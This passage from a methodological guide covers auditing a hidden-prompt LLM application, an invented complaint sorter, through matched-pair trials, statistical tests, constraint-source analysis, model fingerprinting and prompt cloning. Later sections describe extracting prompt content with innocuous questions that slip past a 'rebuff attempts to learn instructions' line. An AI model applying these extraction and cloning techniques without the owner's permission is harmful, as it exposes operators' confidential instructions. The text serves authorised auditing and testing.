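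| "Urgency 1–5" | The prompt has rules for certain scores | The model has only the scale and uses its own judgement | Add the same detail to many unrelated complaints. A rule should move them all to the same score. |
| Three fields on one card | One model call fills all three | Older software sets the category or the urgency | Express the same problem in very different words. Keyword software should often change its answer, and a model should usually keep it. |
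| "Personal details are removed before analysis" | Code removes all personal details before the model call | The code removes only some of them | Submit a made-up complaint about a wrong phone number on a parcel. If the summary quotes the number, the model received it. |

If the sorter's summary quotes the made-up phone number, the removal step is incomplete, but a missing number is only weak evidence that the step works, because a model with a word limit may leave the number out anyway. A short summary is also weak evidence of a word limit, since many models keep summaries short without being told to.

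Other rows may never lead to a firm answer. A very consistent category could come from a good model or from good older software, and staff who use the card may not care which. The row about urgency matters much more to them, because urgency determines whose complaint they read first.

It is also the row with the fewest clues on the screen. The label "Urgency 1–5" shows that a scale exists, but not which details to vary. A tester would reasonably try a deadline, a safety risk, an angry tone and the product's price before thinking to mention that the customer's sister is a lawyer. Nothing on the screen hints at the ban on suggesting compensation.

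## Designing trial submissions

The table of hypotheses lists a deciding observation for each guess, and the tester must now write inputs that produce those observations. Testers call such an input a *trial submission*, and its output should tell rival guesses apart. It helps to note beforehand which card each guess predicts, because if they all predict the same one, the tester uses up part of the rate limit and learns nothing.

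### Ordinary, extreme and unusual inputs

A tester starts with ordinary complaints to learn what a normal card looks like, so that odd ones can be recognised later. A dozen complaints about late parcels and wrong sizes would show the sorter's usual tone, the length of its summaries and the spread of its scores. These complaints would rarely trigger a rule about unusual content, and the tester can't use them to separate the prompt's influence from the model's default behaviour.

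To find a limit on output length, a tester increases one property of the input until the output stops growing with it. Suppose a tool summarizes complaints, and complaints containing 3, 8, 15 and 25 separate facts produce summaries of 16, 31, 39 and 38 words. The levelling off suggests a limit near 40 words. It doesn't reveal how the limit is worded, because "at most 40 words" and "two sentences" could produce similar lengths, and it doesn't show what enforces the limit.

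An off-topic input shows what the tool does when its task doesn't apply. If the tester pastes in a thank-you letter, the sorter will probably return Other with urgency 1, which suggests that the category list has a catch-all. But the prompt has no line about thank-you letters, so the model would be improvising and its answer wouldn't reflect company policy. An empty submission usually reveals even less about the prompt, since ordinary code often rejects it before the model runs.

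Submitting a complaint in another language can help show how the urgency score is set. If the Polish word for "lawyer" raises the score as much as the English one does, the score probably doesn't come from software that searches for English keywords. An English summary of a Polish complaint is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the prompt asks for English, or only that the model follows the language of its instructions. Translation also changes every word at once, and models handle some languages worse than others, so if the card changes, the tester can't tell which difference caused it.

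### Exact repeats

Submitting the same text several times shows how much the output varies when the input doesn't change. Much of this variation depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), two small models at that setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% and 9% of runs. One cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

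Testers of a finished application can rarely choose the temperature, and with some models, including GPT-5, no user can. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore measured GPT-5's variation by running the same task three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements, so a stable average doesn't mean that individual cases are stable.

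The instability tends to affect close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this computational noise has little effect on words whose probability is near 0 or 1, but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The invented sorter might therefore rate a burst boiler 5 every time, but a late birthday present 3 on one run and 4 on the next.

The number of repeats a tester needs depends on how different the inputs are. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends a small pilot followed by the rule

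n = 4 × (variance between repeats ÷ variance between inputs).

Averaging n repeats divides the noise variance by n. When n is large enough that the remaining noise variance is a quarter of the real variance between inputs, the real variance makes up 80% of the total. For 250 distinct questions about brands, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of one question, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, and the interval of 0 to 0.52 was too wide to determine how many runs are needed.

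A tester who compares two nearly identical complaints is closer to the second situation and will probably need more data. But Żatuchin's figures are only a rough guide. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but he withdrew those recommendations because they were based on synthetic data. All the data concern brand recommendations, and he is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the protocol.

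If a complaint about a kettle scores 2 ten times, that is good evidence of how the application scores that complaint, but not of how it scores others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on similar questions in general, and estimates the uncertainty of each differently. On a limited budget, varying the inputs is often better than repeating one. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), sampling five inputs ten times each worked better for detecting changes in models than sampling one input fifty times.

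### Twelve complaints with and without a lawyer

A *matched pair* is two submissions that differ in only one feature. For the invented tool, the tester writes twelve short complaints about different products and submits each one twice, once unchanged and once with the sentence "My sister, who is a lawyer, recommended your shop." The sentence contains no threat, so any change in urgency is unlikely to come from an angry tone.

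With the sentence, all 12 complaints get an urgency of 5. Without it, two do, the ones about a heater that caught fire and a toy with a loose battery. Those two were already at the top of the scale, so adding the sentence couldn't raise their scores. The other ten all score higher with the sentence.

A *sign test* gives the chance of such a result if the sentence had no effect. The tester sets aside the two ties. Each of the other ten pairs would then be as likely to go down as up, like a coin toss, and the chance of all ten going the same way is

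2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 2/1024, or about 0.002.

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, because the tester would have found ten falls just as interesting as ten rises.

A single pair of outputs, one from before a change to the input and one from after it, would have shown very little, because chance alone can make them differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this point and describes a method that suits free text such as the sorter's summaries. The tester draws several outputs for each version of the input, converts them to numbers that represent meaning, and compares the similarities among the original version's outputs with those between the two versions' outputs. The tester then repeatedly shuffles all the outputs into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ as much as the real ones did. This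 *permutation test* detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up, so it might overlook a missing phone number in an otherwise identical summary.

Rauba and colleagues also test changes that shouldn't matter. They put role instructions before a healthcare question. GPT-4's answers showed no detectable shift for four medical roles but a clear one for a comedian. With Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, the doctor role shifted the answers but the comedian role didn't. A tester who tried only the doctor role on Gemma might have attributed the shift to the role's medical content, when the cause was probably the model's general instability.

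The sorter needs the same kind of control. The tester can resubmit the twelve complaints, this time mentioning a sister who is a dentist rather than a lawyer. If the scores still rise, the cause is the extra sentence, or perhaps the mention of a profession. If they don't, the word "lawyer" makes the difference.

### The odds of a written rule

Even with the dentist ruled out, the result shows only that mentioning a lawyer affects the score, not that the hidden prompt contains a rule about lawyers. A model with no such rule may treat lawyers as a sign of trouble and raise the score anyway. A *baseline*, the outputs of a comparable model given the same inputs without the hidden prompt, helps to separate these explanations. Choosing that model is a separate problem. The tester also has to write a bare instruction from the labels on the card, such as "rate the urgency from 1 to 5", because otherwise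 the model would probably just reply to the customer.

Suppose the baseline gives 5 in 60% of the lawyer cases, and that a written rule would give 5 in 95%, allowing for occasional lapses. The probability of twelve fives in twelve is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, with the rule and 0.6¹², or about 0.002, without it. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

(0.95 / 0.6)¹² ≈ 248.

The result therefore favours the rule by about 248 to 1. The tester multiplies this by the odds before the test to get the final odds. Somebody who started at 1 to 4, thinking a rule less likely than a habit of the model, would end at about 62 to 1. A more sceptical tester who started at 1 to 100 would end at only about 2.5 to 1. In both cases the odds favour some rule in the application, but the test can't show that the rule is in the prompt, because code that searches for the word "lawyer" would produce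 the same twelve fives.

The calculation assumes that the twelve results are independent under each explanation, meaning that once the explanation is known, one card doesn't help predict the next. Near copies and exact repeats break this assumption. If the twelve complaints were four complaints in three nearly identical versions each, the evidence would be closer to (0.95/0.6)⁴, or about 6 to 1. Chen and colleagues assume independence when they calculate how reliably their test detects a copied prompt, but they acknowledge that questions from one collection are somewhat correlated.

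An error in the baseline matters more because it affects all twelve results at once. The tester may doubt that the comparable model is a good match, and think that the sorter's own model, without a rule, is equally likely to give 5 in 90% or in 30% of lawyer cases. The average is still 60%, but the probability of twelve fives is now (0.9¹² + 0.3¹²)/2, or about 0.14. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 248 to about 4 and the final odds to roughly even.

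Better inputs can fix much of this. A complaint that mentions a lawyer for an obviously harmless reason should get a low score from almost any model without the rule. If the baseline gave such complaints a 5 only 10% of the time, a 5 on all three of three trials would favour the rule by (0.95/0.1)³, or about 857 to 1. Three well-chosen complaints would then be stronger evidence than the original twelve, and a moderate error in the baseline would matter less.

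### Rules that few inputs trigger

Finding a rule like this with random complaints takes many submissions. If 2% of ordinary complaints trigger it, the chance that n of them all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so the tester needs 149 submissions for a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once. OpenEvidence allows the general public two questions a week, and at that rate the test would take almost a year and a half.

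A tester can also trigger a rule without noticing it. Two of the twelve complaints without a lawyer scored 5 for other reasons. At that rate, 149 random complaints would include about 25 that scored 5 for other reasons and roughly three that did so because of the lawyer rule. A tester reading the cards might well miss the connection, which was obvious from the 24 submissions in matched pairs.

Chen and colleagues ranked questions by how much the outputs changed when they replaced the protected prompt with an unrelated one, and kept the questions with the largest changes. On new exam questions, this selection raised their detection score from 0.878 to 0.980, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The ranking was easy for them because they owned the prompt, but an outside tester can do something similar by writing two rival prompts, running both on the comparable model and keeping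 the complaints that get different outputs. Borderline complaints are good candidates, because Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that very small changes in a model affect its output on inputs with two nearly tied answers.

To test for a prohibition, the tester needs inputs that would otherwise produce the forbidden output. For the ban on suggesting compensation, the tester could look for ordinary refund requests for which the baseline suggests compensation 30% of the time. If the sorter had no ban, the chance of getting twelve cards in a row without that suggestion would be only about 1.4%.

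Targeted inputs only test for rules that somebody has already thought of. A tester who focuses on lawyers, injuries and refunds would miss a rule about complaints from schools, for example. It makes sense to reserve some submissions for varied, ordinary complaints and to use any strange card that results as a source of new guesses.

### Time, memory and stored answers

All these comparisons assume that the tool stayed the same and treated each submission separately. A tester can check this only with good records. For example, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which sent 200 identical requests to each of several models, records the date and time of the calls, the model requested, the model named in the response, and that every request began a new conversation. It lists as unknown the settings that the providers don't disclose. A tester of the sorter can't see the model's name,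 but can record the time, the exact text, the full card, the response time, the order within each pair and whether the session was new.

The order of submissions matters because other things change during a test. If the tester submits all the plain complaints in the morning and all the lawyer versions in the afternoon, anything that changed at noon will look like an effect of the lawyer. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reduces this risk by running both halves of each comparison on the same day. Running them minutes apart, with a coin toss to decide which goes first, is better still. Any order effect then appears in the records as a difference between first and second submissions, regardless of version.

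Conversation memory is one kind of order effect. Many chatbots send earlier messages to the model along with the new one, so a complaint about a lawyer could raise the next complaint's score. The clearest sign is a card that mentions something from an earlier submission. A tester can also resubmit the first complaint at the end of a session and again in a new one. If only the new session reproduces the original score, memory is the likely cause, though the tester needs to repeat each submission a few times to rule out chance. The invented sorter makes a separate call for each complaint, but a tester would have to establish that.

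Silent updates are common enough to plan for. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses through which programs use a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the providers they asked about changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. In their 2026 study, they monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days, and 8 appeared to change. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

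Those rates imply a chance of very roughly 3% to 9% that the model behind an application changes during a two-week test, before counting edits to the prompt. A tester can watch for this by submitting the same few complaints at the start of every session. After an update, the responses to several of them usually shift on the same date and stay that way. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test for such shifts in collected text. Some faults affect only part of the traffic and look more like extra noise. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

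Caching means that the application stores an output and returns it when the same input arrives again. Ten submissions of the same input may then return one stored output ten times, which would make the tool look perfectly consistent. Caching typically produces identical summaries and much faster responses after the first submission. Neither sign is conclusive, since a model at a low temperature may also repeat itself and the server may have become less busy.

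To avoid cached answers, the tester can ask the owner to switch off the cache for the test account. This is simpler than making a small change to each repeat, which would mean measuring sensitivity to wording along with randomness. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the input raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for one model and from 9% to 27% for the other. Cached answers can also hide a model update, because the application would keep returning the old model's cards for the fixed complaints.

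### Many guesses and fresh trials

A tester who can't see the prompt may try twenty features, such as deadlines, prices, capital letters and the customer's age, before finding one that seems to matter. If none of them had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentioned only the successful test would therefore look convincing without being good evidence that the feature matters.

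One remedy, which Rauba and colleagues use, is the *Bonferroni correction*. It divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With twenty features, the threshold becomes 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the lawyer result at 0.002 just passes. But if the tester checked all three of the card's fields for every feature, there were sixty tests, the threshold is about 0.0008, and the result fails. Testers often glance at differences without counting them, so the true number of tests can be hard to establish.

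Fresh confirmation trials avoid most of this difficulty. The tester uses the first round only to choose a hypothesis, then writes down one prediction, including the field, the direction and the number of pairs, and tests it on new complaints. Suppose the first round also suggested that mentioning a birthday lowers urgency, because urgency fell in all six pairs that differed (p about 0.03). If urgency then rises in three of the next eight pairs, falls in three and stays the same in two, the tester should drop the hypothesis.

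A two-sided sign test needs at least six differing pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. Tied pairs don't count, so a trial should start with more than six. Very small trials also miss real effects. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs detected even a large difference less than a fifth of the time, and detecting one 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

For the sorter, the tester might write twelve new complaints with low expected urgency, ideally without looking at the old ones, and predict that mentioning a lawyer will move the score to 5. If the prediction holds in every pair, chance and selective reporting are no longer plausible explanations. This would confirm the effect only for lawyers. A regulator, a court or a consumer helpline might have the same effect, but each is a separate hypothesis that needs its own pairs.

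## Finding where an output constraint comes from

The twelve fives made a rule about lawyers likely, but they couldn't show whether the rule was in the prompt or in code. The same problem arises with every *output constraint*, meaning any limit on the output's form or content, whatever enforces it. A constraint can have five sources:

- an instruction in the prompt, such as "at most 40 words"
- structured output, which restricts the model while it generates
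- a token limit, which stops generation after a set number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time
- code or a filter that checks, changes or blocks the finished output
- the model's trained habits, which appear without any instruction

A tester who wants to describe the hidden prompt needs to separate the limits it sets from those set by the other four sources. An owner who wants to change a limit also needs to know its source, since rewriting the prompt won't remove a filter. Several sources often act together, so *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which measures structured output in small models, treats the observed behaviour as the combined result of the model, the prompt, the generation method, the schema and the validation code.

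### How structured output works

The developer starts by writing a *schema*, a formal description of the permitted output. A schema for the invented sorter could list three fields and allow five values for the category. Software converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that determines which tokens may follow any partial output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the rest as a loop:

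1. The software works out where the output so far stands in the grammar.
2. It masks every token that would break the grammar, so that the model cannot choose it.
3. The model scores the possible next tokens, and the software applies the mask to the scores.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and starts again, until the model ends the output.

For example, a customer complains that the shop won't take back a lamp. When the model reaches the category field, it might give "Returns" a probability of 50%, "Delivery" 30%, "Product" 15% and "Other" 5%. "Returns" isn't in the schema, so the software masks it, and the other three rise to 60%, 30% and 10%. The card will probably show "Delivery", with no sign that the model gave "Returns" the highest probability.

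Developers rarely build grammar-based output constraints themselves, because the large model providers offer them. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's current documentation, describes a delay the first time a developer uses a schema, while the software compiles it into a grammar. Anthropic then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to the model. Some of the hidden text in such an application therefore comes from the provider, and the developer may never have read it.

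The guarantee has exceptions, some of them visible from outside. A refusal for safety reasons takes precedence over the schema. Output that reaches the token limit stops there, even if it is incomplete. Anthropic also warns that a value may differ from the schema in capitalisation, so a card reading "Late delivery" one day and "Late Delivery" the next doesn't rule out a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the equivalent guide, adds that a content filter can halt generation partway.

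The OpenAI guide also warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, so completely unrelated input can produce made-up values. If a tester pastes a soup recipe into a complaint tool that uses a schema, the tool may well return a well-formed card with an urgency score. A model with only a written instruction can more easily reply that the text isn't a complaint.

A schema can't enforce a rule about meaning, such as "Never suggest compensation". OpenAI's software can enforce a minimum and a maximum for a number, but Anthropic's rejects a schema that contains them. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries therefore remove the range from the schema, write it into the field's description for the model to read, and in some cases check the finished output against it. A formal limit of 1 to 5 then reaches the model as a written instruction. A developer can avoid this by listing the five permitted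 numbers in the schema instead.

There is good evidence that the commercial services are reliable, though some of it comes from the providers. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported full adherence in the company's own evaluation when the feature launched in 2024. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on about 10,000 real schemas. The two commercial systems, from OpenAI and Google, generally accepted the smallest share of schemas but complied very reliably with those they accepted. A model with no enforcement had the lowest compliance.

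Masking can block only what the developer has specified. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played the party game Taboo, describing a word without using certain related words. With masking, the small model Gemma 3 4B reached 98.5% compliance in one version and 96.4% in another. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b reached 92.3% and 87.1%, lower than the 97.4% it reached when the researchers only put the rule in the prompt. In nearly all the remaining failures under masking, the models leaked the target word itself. So a few violations don't rule out masking unless the tester knows exactly what the mask covers.

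### How often models follow written format instructions

A prompt can't force a model to follow an instruction, so a tester needs to know roughly how often models comply. Compliance varies widely with the instruction. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by putting a schema in the prompt and asking them to follow it. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 97.9% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 93.9%. The researchers work for a company that includes its own model in the ranking, but that gives them no obvious reason to inflate the other models' scores.

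Output can follow every format rule and still be wrong. The best model in that test got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right on text, the easiest of the three kinds of material. Similarly, an urgency of 5 on the sorter's card may be valid but a poor judgement.

Other measured rates are much lower. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), six models followed a written instruction to answer in JSON 92.5% of the time on average. On the paper's stricter measure of reliability, the average was 56.8%, and GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 52.9%. The models span several generations, and newer ones probably do better. Still, a tester can't derive a single expected rate from knowing only that "modern models follow format instructions".

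Length instructions can be hard for models to follow. In *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a multilingual test of older models, GPT-4o met word-count instructions 67.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 73.3%. The best current models do far better when the range is reasonable. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a word range for short aesthetic critiques, and GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B stayed within it every time. Three weaker models stayed within it less than half the time. With no range in the prompt, average lengths ran from 240 to 397 words, so the instruction clearly affected even the models that overshot it.

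A very tight limit shows the difference between a requested length and an enforced one. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed inputs and outputs, the prompt in one condition asked for 15 tokens, and software capped the output at 20. The models exceeded the requested length 99.0% of the time. Their outputs averaged 19.8 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached the cap. A tester who measured only length would have found a very consistent limit and might have wrongly attributed it to the prompt.

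Models sometimes comply almost perfectly with an instruction because it asks for what they would do anyway. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models followed "use positive language" at least 99.5% of the time, as judged by another model, but they would probably have written positively without the instruction. By contrast, when the models in the Taboo study weren't told about the forbidden words, they avoided them in only about 25% to 34% of cases. Comparing behaviour with and without an instruction is the main way to tell whether the instruction changes behaviour or merely describes it.

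### Signs that separate the sources

None of the signs below belongs to one source alone, so the table pairs each with a rival.

| Sign | First source to suspect | What else could cause it | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional small violations, such as 43 words under an apparent limit of 40 | Written instruction | A trained habit whose natural spread ends near 40 | Run the same inputs through the baseline. A habit should produce a similar spread there. |
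| No violations in many submissions | Structured output | Code that replaces invalid values, or an easy instruction that a strong model almost always follows | Use inputs for which the baseline breaks the limit. This may still leave all three possible. |
| Output stops in mid-sentence | Token limit | A content filter that halts generation, or code that trims the text | Compare the stopping points. Trimming tends to stop at the same character count, and a filter at similar subject matter. |
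| The same error text every time | Code after generation | Code that rejects the input before the model runs | Compare response times. An error that appears at once suggests an input check. |
| An unusual delay | A failed check followed by a retry | First use of a schema, or a busy server | Repeat the input several times. A schema delay should disappear, while retries should recur for difficult inputs. |
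| The baseline behaves identically | Trained habit | An instruction that asks for what the model would do anyway | Look for inputs on which the baseline stops behaving this way. |

Delays are the weakest of these signs. Geng and colleagues found that one system typically took 3 to 8 seconds to compile a schema and another took about a hundredth of a second, so only the first delay would be noticeable. On a busy application, other users will usually have triggered the compilation already. Retries don't necessarily indicate structured output, because developers also use them where the software guarantees only valid JSON and the application's code must check the fields.

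Very short outputs can also be mistaken for truncated ones. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), researchers asked models for an exact number of words, and Gemini 3.1 averaged under three words whether they asked for five or twelve. The researchers found no evidence that the token limit had cut anything off, because the longest response used 15 tokens and the limit was 120. A tester who sees only a card doesn't have token counts, but can look for broken sentences before attributing the short output to a token limit.

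It may be impossible to find the source of the behaviour in the last row of the table. If the instruction is to be polite and the model is always polite anyway, the outputs are the same with and without the instruction. The tester can then report the behaviour and say that its source is undetermined.

### Three hundred cards from the sorter

In the invented example, the tester has now submitted 300 varied complaints through the test account. Every card shows one of the five categories.

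If the tool really broke the list with probability p, the chance of no violation in 300 submissions would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 clean cards. The rule assumes that the submissions are independent and resemble the inputs the tester cares about. A tester who submitted 300 complaints about parcels would learn little about how the tool labels a complaint in Polish.

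A violation rate below 1% is consistent with a schema and is strong evidence against a written instruction followed by a mediocre model. At a violation rate of 3%, 300 clean cards would occur about once in 9,000 attempts. But a strong model could produce the same result from a written instruction. At the 99.3% compliance that Singh and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, the chance of 300 clean cards is about 12%. Their schemas were much harder than a list of five words, so compliance here could be higher, and at 99.9% the chance would be 74%. The count alone doesn't prove that software enforces the constraint, but the tester can reasonably call it likely, especially since the card has fixed fields.

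The count also can't show when the enforcement happens, because code that changes every unlisted label to Other would give the same clean record as masking. To distinguish the two, the tester could collect complaints for which the baseline invents a label such as Returns, and run them through the sorter. Masking would push many of these into the next most likely category, while replacement would send them all to Other. This test works only if the sorter's model would often produce unlisted labels without enforcement, and a model whose prompt contains the list rarely does. In the invented tool, code restricts the values that reach the card, so a tester who reported "a schema" might be right about the behaviour but wrong about the mechanism.

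Of the 300 summaries, 294 have 40 words or fewer. The other six have between 41 and 44, and all six end in a complete sentence. A hard limit of 40 words would have prevented these six, so any one of them is enough to rule it out. A token limit doesn't explain the lengths either, because it would have cut off the longest summaries partway through a sentence. There may still be a higher token limit that none of the summaries reach.

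The remaining explanations are an instruction or a habit of the model. If the baseline's summaries of the same complaints run from 35 to 80 words and mostly exceed 40, while the tool's exceed 40 in 2% of cases, a habit is a poor explanation. A written limit near 40 words fits well, whatever its exact wording.

The tester also put a made-up name in every complaint, and no card repeats one. Each summary either refers to "the customer" or doesn't mention the person. This uniformity suggests code, but a model may also avoid names by habit or because its prompt forbids them. If the baseline uses the customer's name in a third of its summaries, habit can't explain 300 summaries without one.

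To test whether an instruction or code is removing names, the tester can use words that are names only in some contexts. For example, a complaint might mention a vacuum cleaner sold as the Henry. A model instructed to leave out customers' names would normally recognise the product and keep the word. Simple code that deletes anything on a list of first names would remove it, and the summary would mention only a vacuum cleaner. If the names of a dozen such products are removed, code is much the better explanation. The result would be less clear if the application used more sophisticated software, which can also distinguish people from products.

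The sentences read naturally around the missing names, with no gaps or fixed placeholders. Code that removed names from a finished summary would tend to leave such marks. This suggests that the names are removed before the model call, as the small print on the screen indicates. In that case, the code changes the model's input rather than constraining its output, and the model summarizes what is left.

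### Identifying the model from its answers

Most of these arguments need a baseline from a comparable model. An authorised tester should first ask the owner which model the tool uses. If the owner doesn't know or won't tell, the tester can try *fingerprinting*, which means identifying a model from its characteristic answers.

Asking an application which model it uses is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could give their own name correctly and that several gave a wrong one. SOLAR, which is not an OpenAI model, gave its name as GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. A system prompt can also assign the model a false name.

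Their method, LLMmap, instead sends eight queries and gives the answers to a small classifier. The queries include questions about the model's training, requests that most models refuse, contested ethical questions and text that mixes languages. A query is useful if different models answer it differently but the same model answers it similarly under different system prompts. To train the classifier, the researchers simulated applications with varied system prompts and settings, then tested it on prompts not used in training. It identified the correct model version out of 42 in 95.3% of cases with all eight queries, and in about 90% with three.

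This figure applies when the model is one of the 42 used in training. A more flexible version compares the answers with a library that anyone can add new models to, and it reached 81.2% on models left out of training. Some of the errors come from confusing closely related models. The classifier did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a version that another company had trained further.

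Newer tests with longer, more realistic system prompts have produced much lower figures. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) used 18 prompt configurations and 27 candidate models. LLMmap ranked the right model first only 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a general-purpose prompt, and 57.4% when they came from the other configurations and the choice was among 12 models. ZeroPrint, introduced in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), reached 48.1% and 78.2% in the same two tests. Both methods are rivals to the one *AdaptPrint* proposes, so an independent comparison might give higher figures. A drop is still plausible, because a long prompt about databases influences the answer to almost any question, and reference answers collected without that prompt match poorly.

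Their remedy is to use the application's own answers as the starting point. An auxiliary model writes an ordinary question on the application's subject. The tester submits it and compares the answer in three ways:

- Each candidate model answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives part of the application's answer and continues it, and the tester compares the continuation with the real one.
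- The application and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the first question and answer as context.

The second and third comparisons help because much of the candidate's input is now the application's own text, which reduces the influence of the missing system prompt. With three starting questions (six queries to the application), AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top three 90.3% of the time. With one starting question, it ranked the right model first between 56.0% and 65.7% of the time.

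On-topic questions are also less likely to be flagged by an off-topic filter. In the test, the filter flagged 133 of the 144 LLMmap queries but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 starting questions. The owner's letter of permission also has to cover less, since LLMmap's set includes requests designed to provoke refusals and queries that try to override the prompt.

The 27 candidates behind the 80.6% figure included no Claude model, so an application built on Claude would have no correct match among them. Li and colleagues handle such cases by rejecting a match unless the best candidate beats the second by a set margin, but this also rejects some correct matches. The method also assumes that one model answers every request, while some applications send different requests to different models.

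Some services report how many tokens they counted in each input. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so these counts give a clue to the underlying model that takes less effort to obtain. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that uses them to detect related models. The test worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it, but on new data it detected only half of the related pairs it could assess. Matching counts are good evidence that two services divide text in the same way, which is a weaker claim than that they share a model.

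The sorter is a difficult target for all of these methods. It summarises questions instead of answering them, so most of LLMmap's queries would produce only a card about an odd complaint. It has no conversation memory, so the tester can't ask a follow-up, and half of a 40-word summary is very little text to continue. The tester can still give the candidates a rough version of the sorter's task, with the same three fields, and compare their summaries with the real ones over many complaints. Accuracy would probably be well below 80%, but nobody seems to have measured it for a tool this restricted.

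Keeping several candidate models is therefore safer than relying on one. The tester can run the harmless-lawyer complaints on the three closest models with the same schema. If they give urgency 5 to 6%, 10% and 14% of the complaints, the evidence for a lawyer rule hardly depends on which of them the retailer uses. If one of them gives it to 70%, the twelve fives could be that model's ordinary behaviour, and the tester needs to identify the retailer's model or write better complaints.

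## Rebuilding the hidden prompt from ordinary outputs

The tester of the invented sorter now has a list of findings, including the five categories, the limit of about 40 words and the effect of mentioning a lawyer. A *rebuilt prompt* combines such findings into one text that should make a comparable model behave like the tool, even if its wording differs from the original. With a good rebuilt prompt, the tester can try thousands of complaints without using up the tool's rate limit, and can show the retailer which instruction probably causes a fault.

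Researchers have rebuilt prompts in two main ways. One is *prompt cloning*, in which they assemble a new prompt from what the application reveals in ordinary answers. The other is to train an *inversion model*, which takes outputs and generates the prompt that probably produced them.

### The elements of a system prompt

Qian and colleagues began their work on prompt cloning by asking what system prompts usually contain. They took 250 prompts from a public collection and kept 170, dropping those that were very short, were not in English or contained web addresses, which usually indicate tools. A language model split each prompt into labelled parts. Because the labels varied ("task" in one prompt, "job" or "goal" in another), the researchers converted them into numbers that represent meaning and used these to group labels with similar meanings.

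They illustrate the resulting elements with the prompt of a baking assistant:

- **Role:** a cookie helper
- **Tone:** fun, warm, energetic and humorous
- **Goal:** help users with cookie recipes and baking
- **Steps:** ask for clarification, so that the help is accurate
- **Constraints:** use simple language, and steer the conversation back to baking if it drifts

The elements can overlap. In the invented sorter's prompt, "Choose one category" could be a step or a constraint. That prompt also specifies no tone and consists mostly of constraints. The scheme fits simple assistants best because the filter removed prompts that seemed to use tools.

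### From harmless questions to a clone

The next step is to write questions that each draw out one element. Qian and colleagues required every question to fit the application's subject and sound like something a normal user might ask. They wrote a few questions for each element by hand and used a language model to produce more.

To draw out the tone, for example, they complimented the baking assistant on how pleasant it was to talk to and asked how it managed this. The reply listed humour, encouragement and a warm, cosy tone, which is close to the wording of the hidden prompt. The prompt also contained a line telling the model to rebuff attempts to learn its instructions, and the compliment didn't trigger it. (Stricter versions of that line sometimes made the model refuse even compliments.)

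The question is harmless, but the answer is a *self-report*, the application's description of its own instructions. A friendly model might list the same qualities without being instructed to have them. The reply to an ordinary request is better evidence. When a user of a similar baking assistant complained about a failed batch of cookies, the reply was full of jokes and cheering that the user hadn't asked for.

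The researchers then turn the collected answers into a prompt:

1. Split every answer into sentences.
2. Take each sentence in turn and group it with any later sentences whose meaning is similar enough.
3. Keep the sentence with the most words from each group.
4. Join the kept sentences to form the clone.

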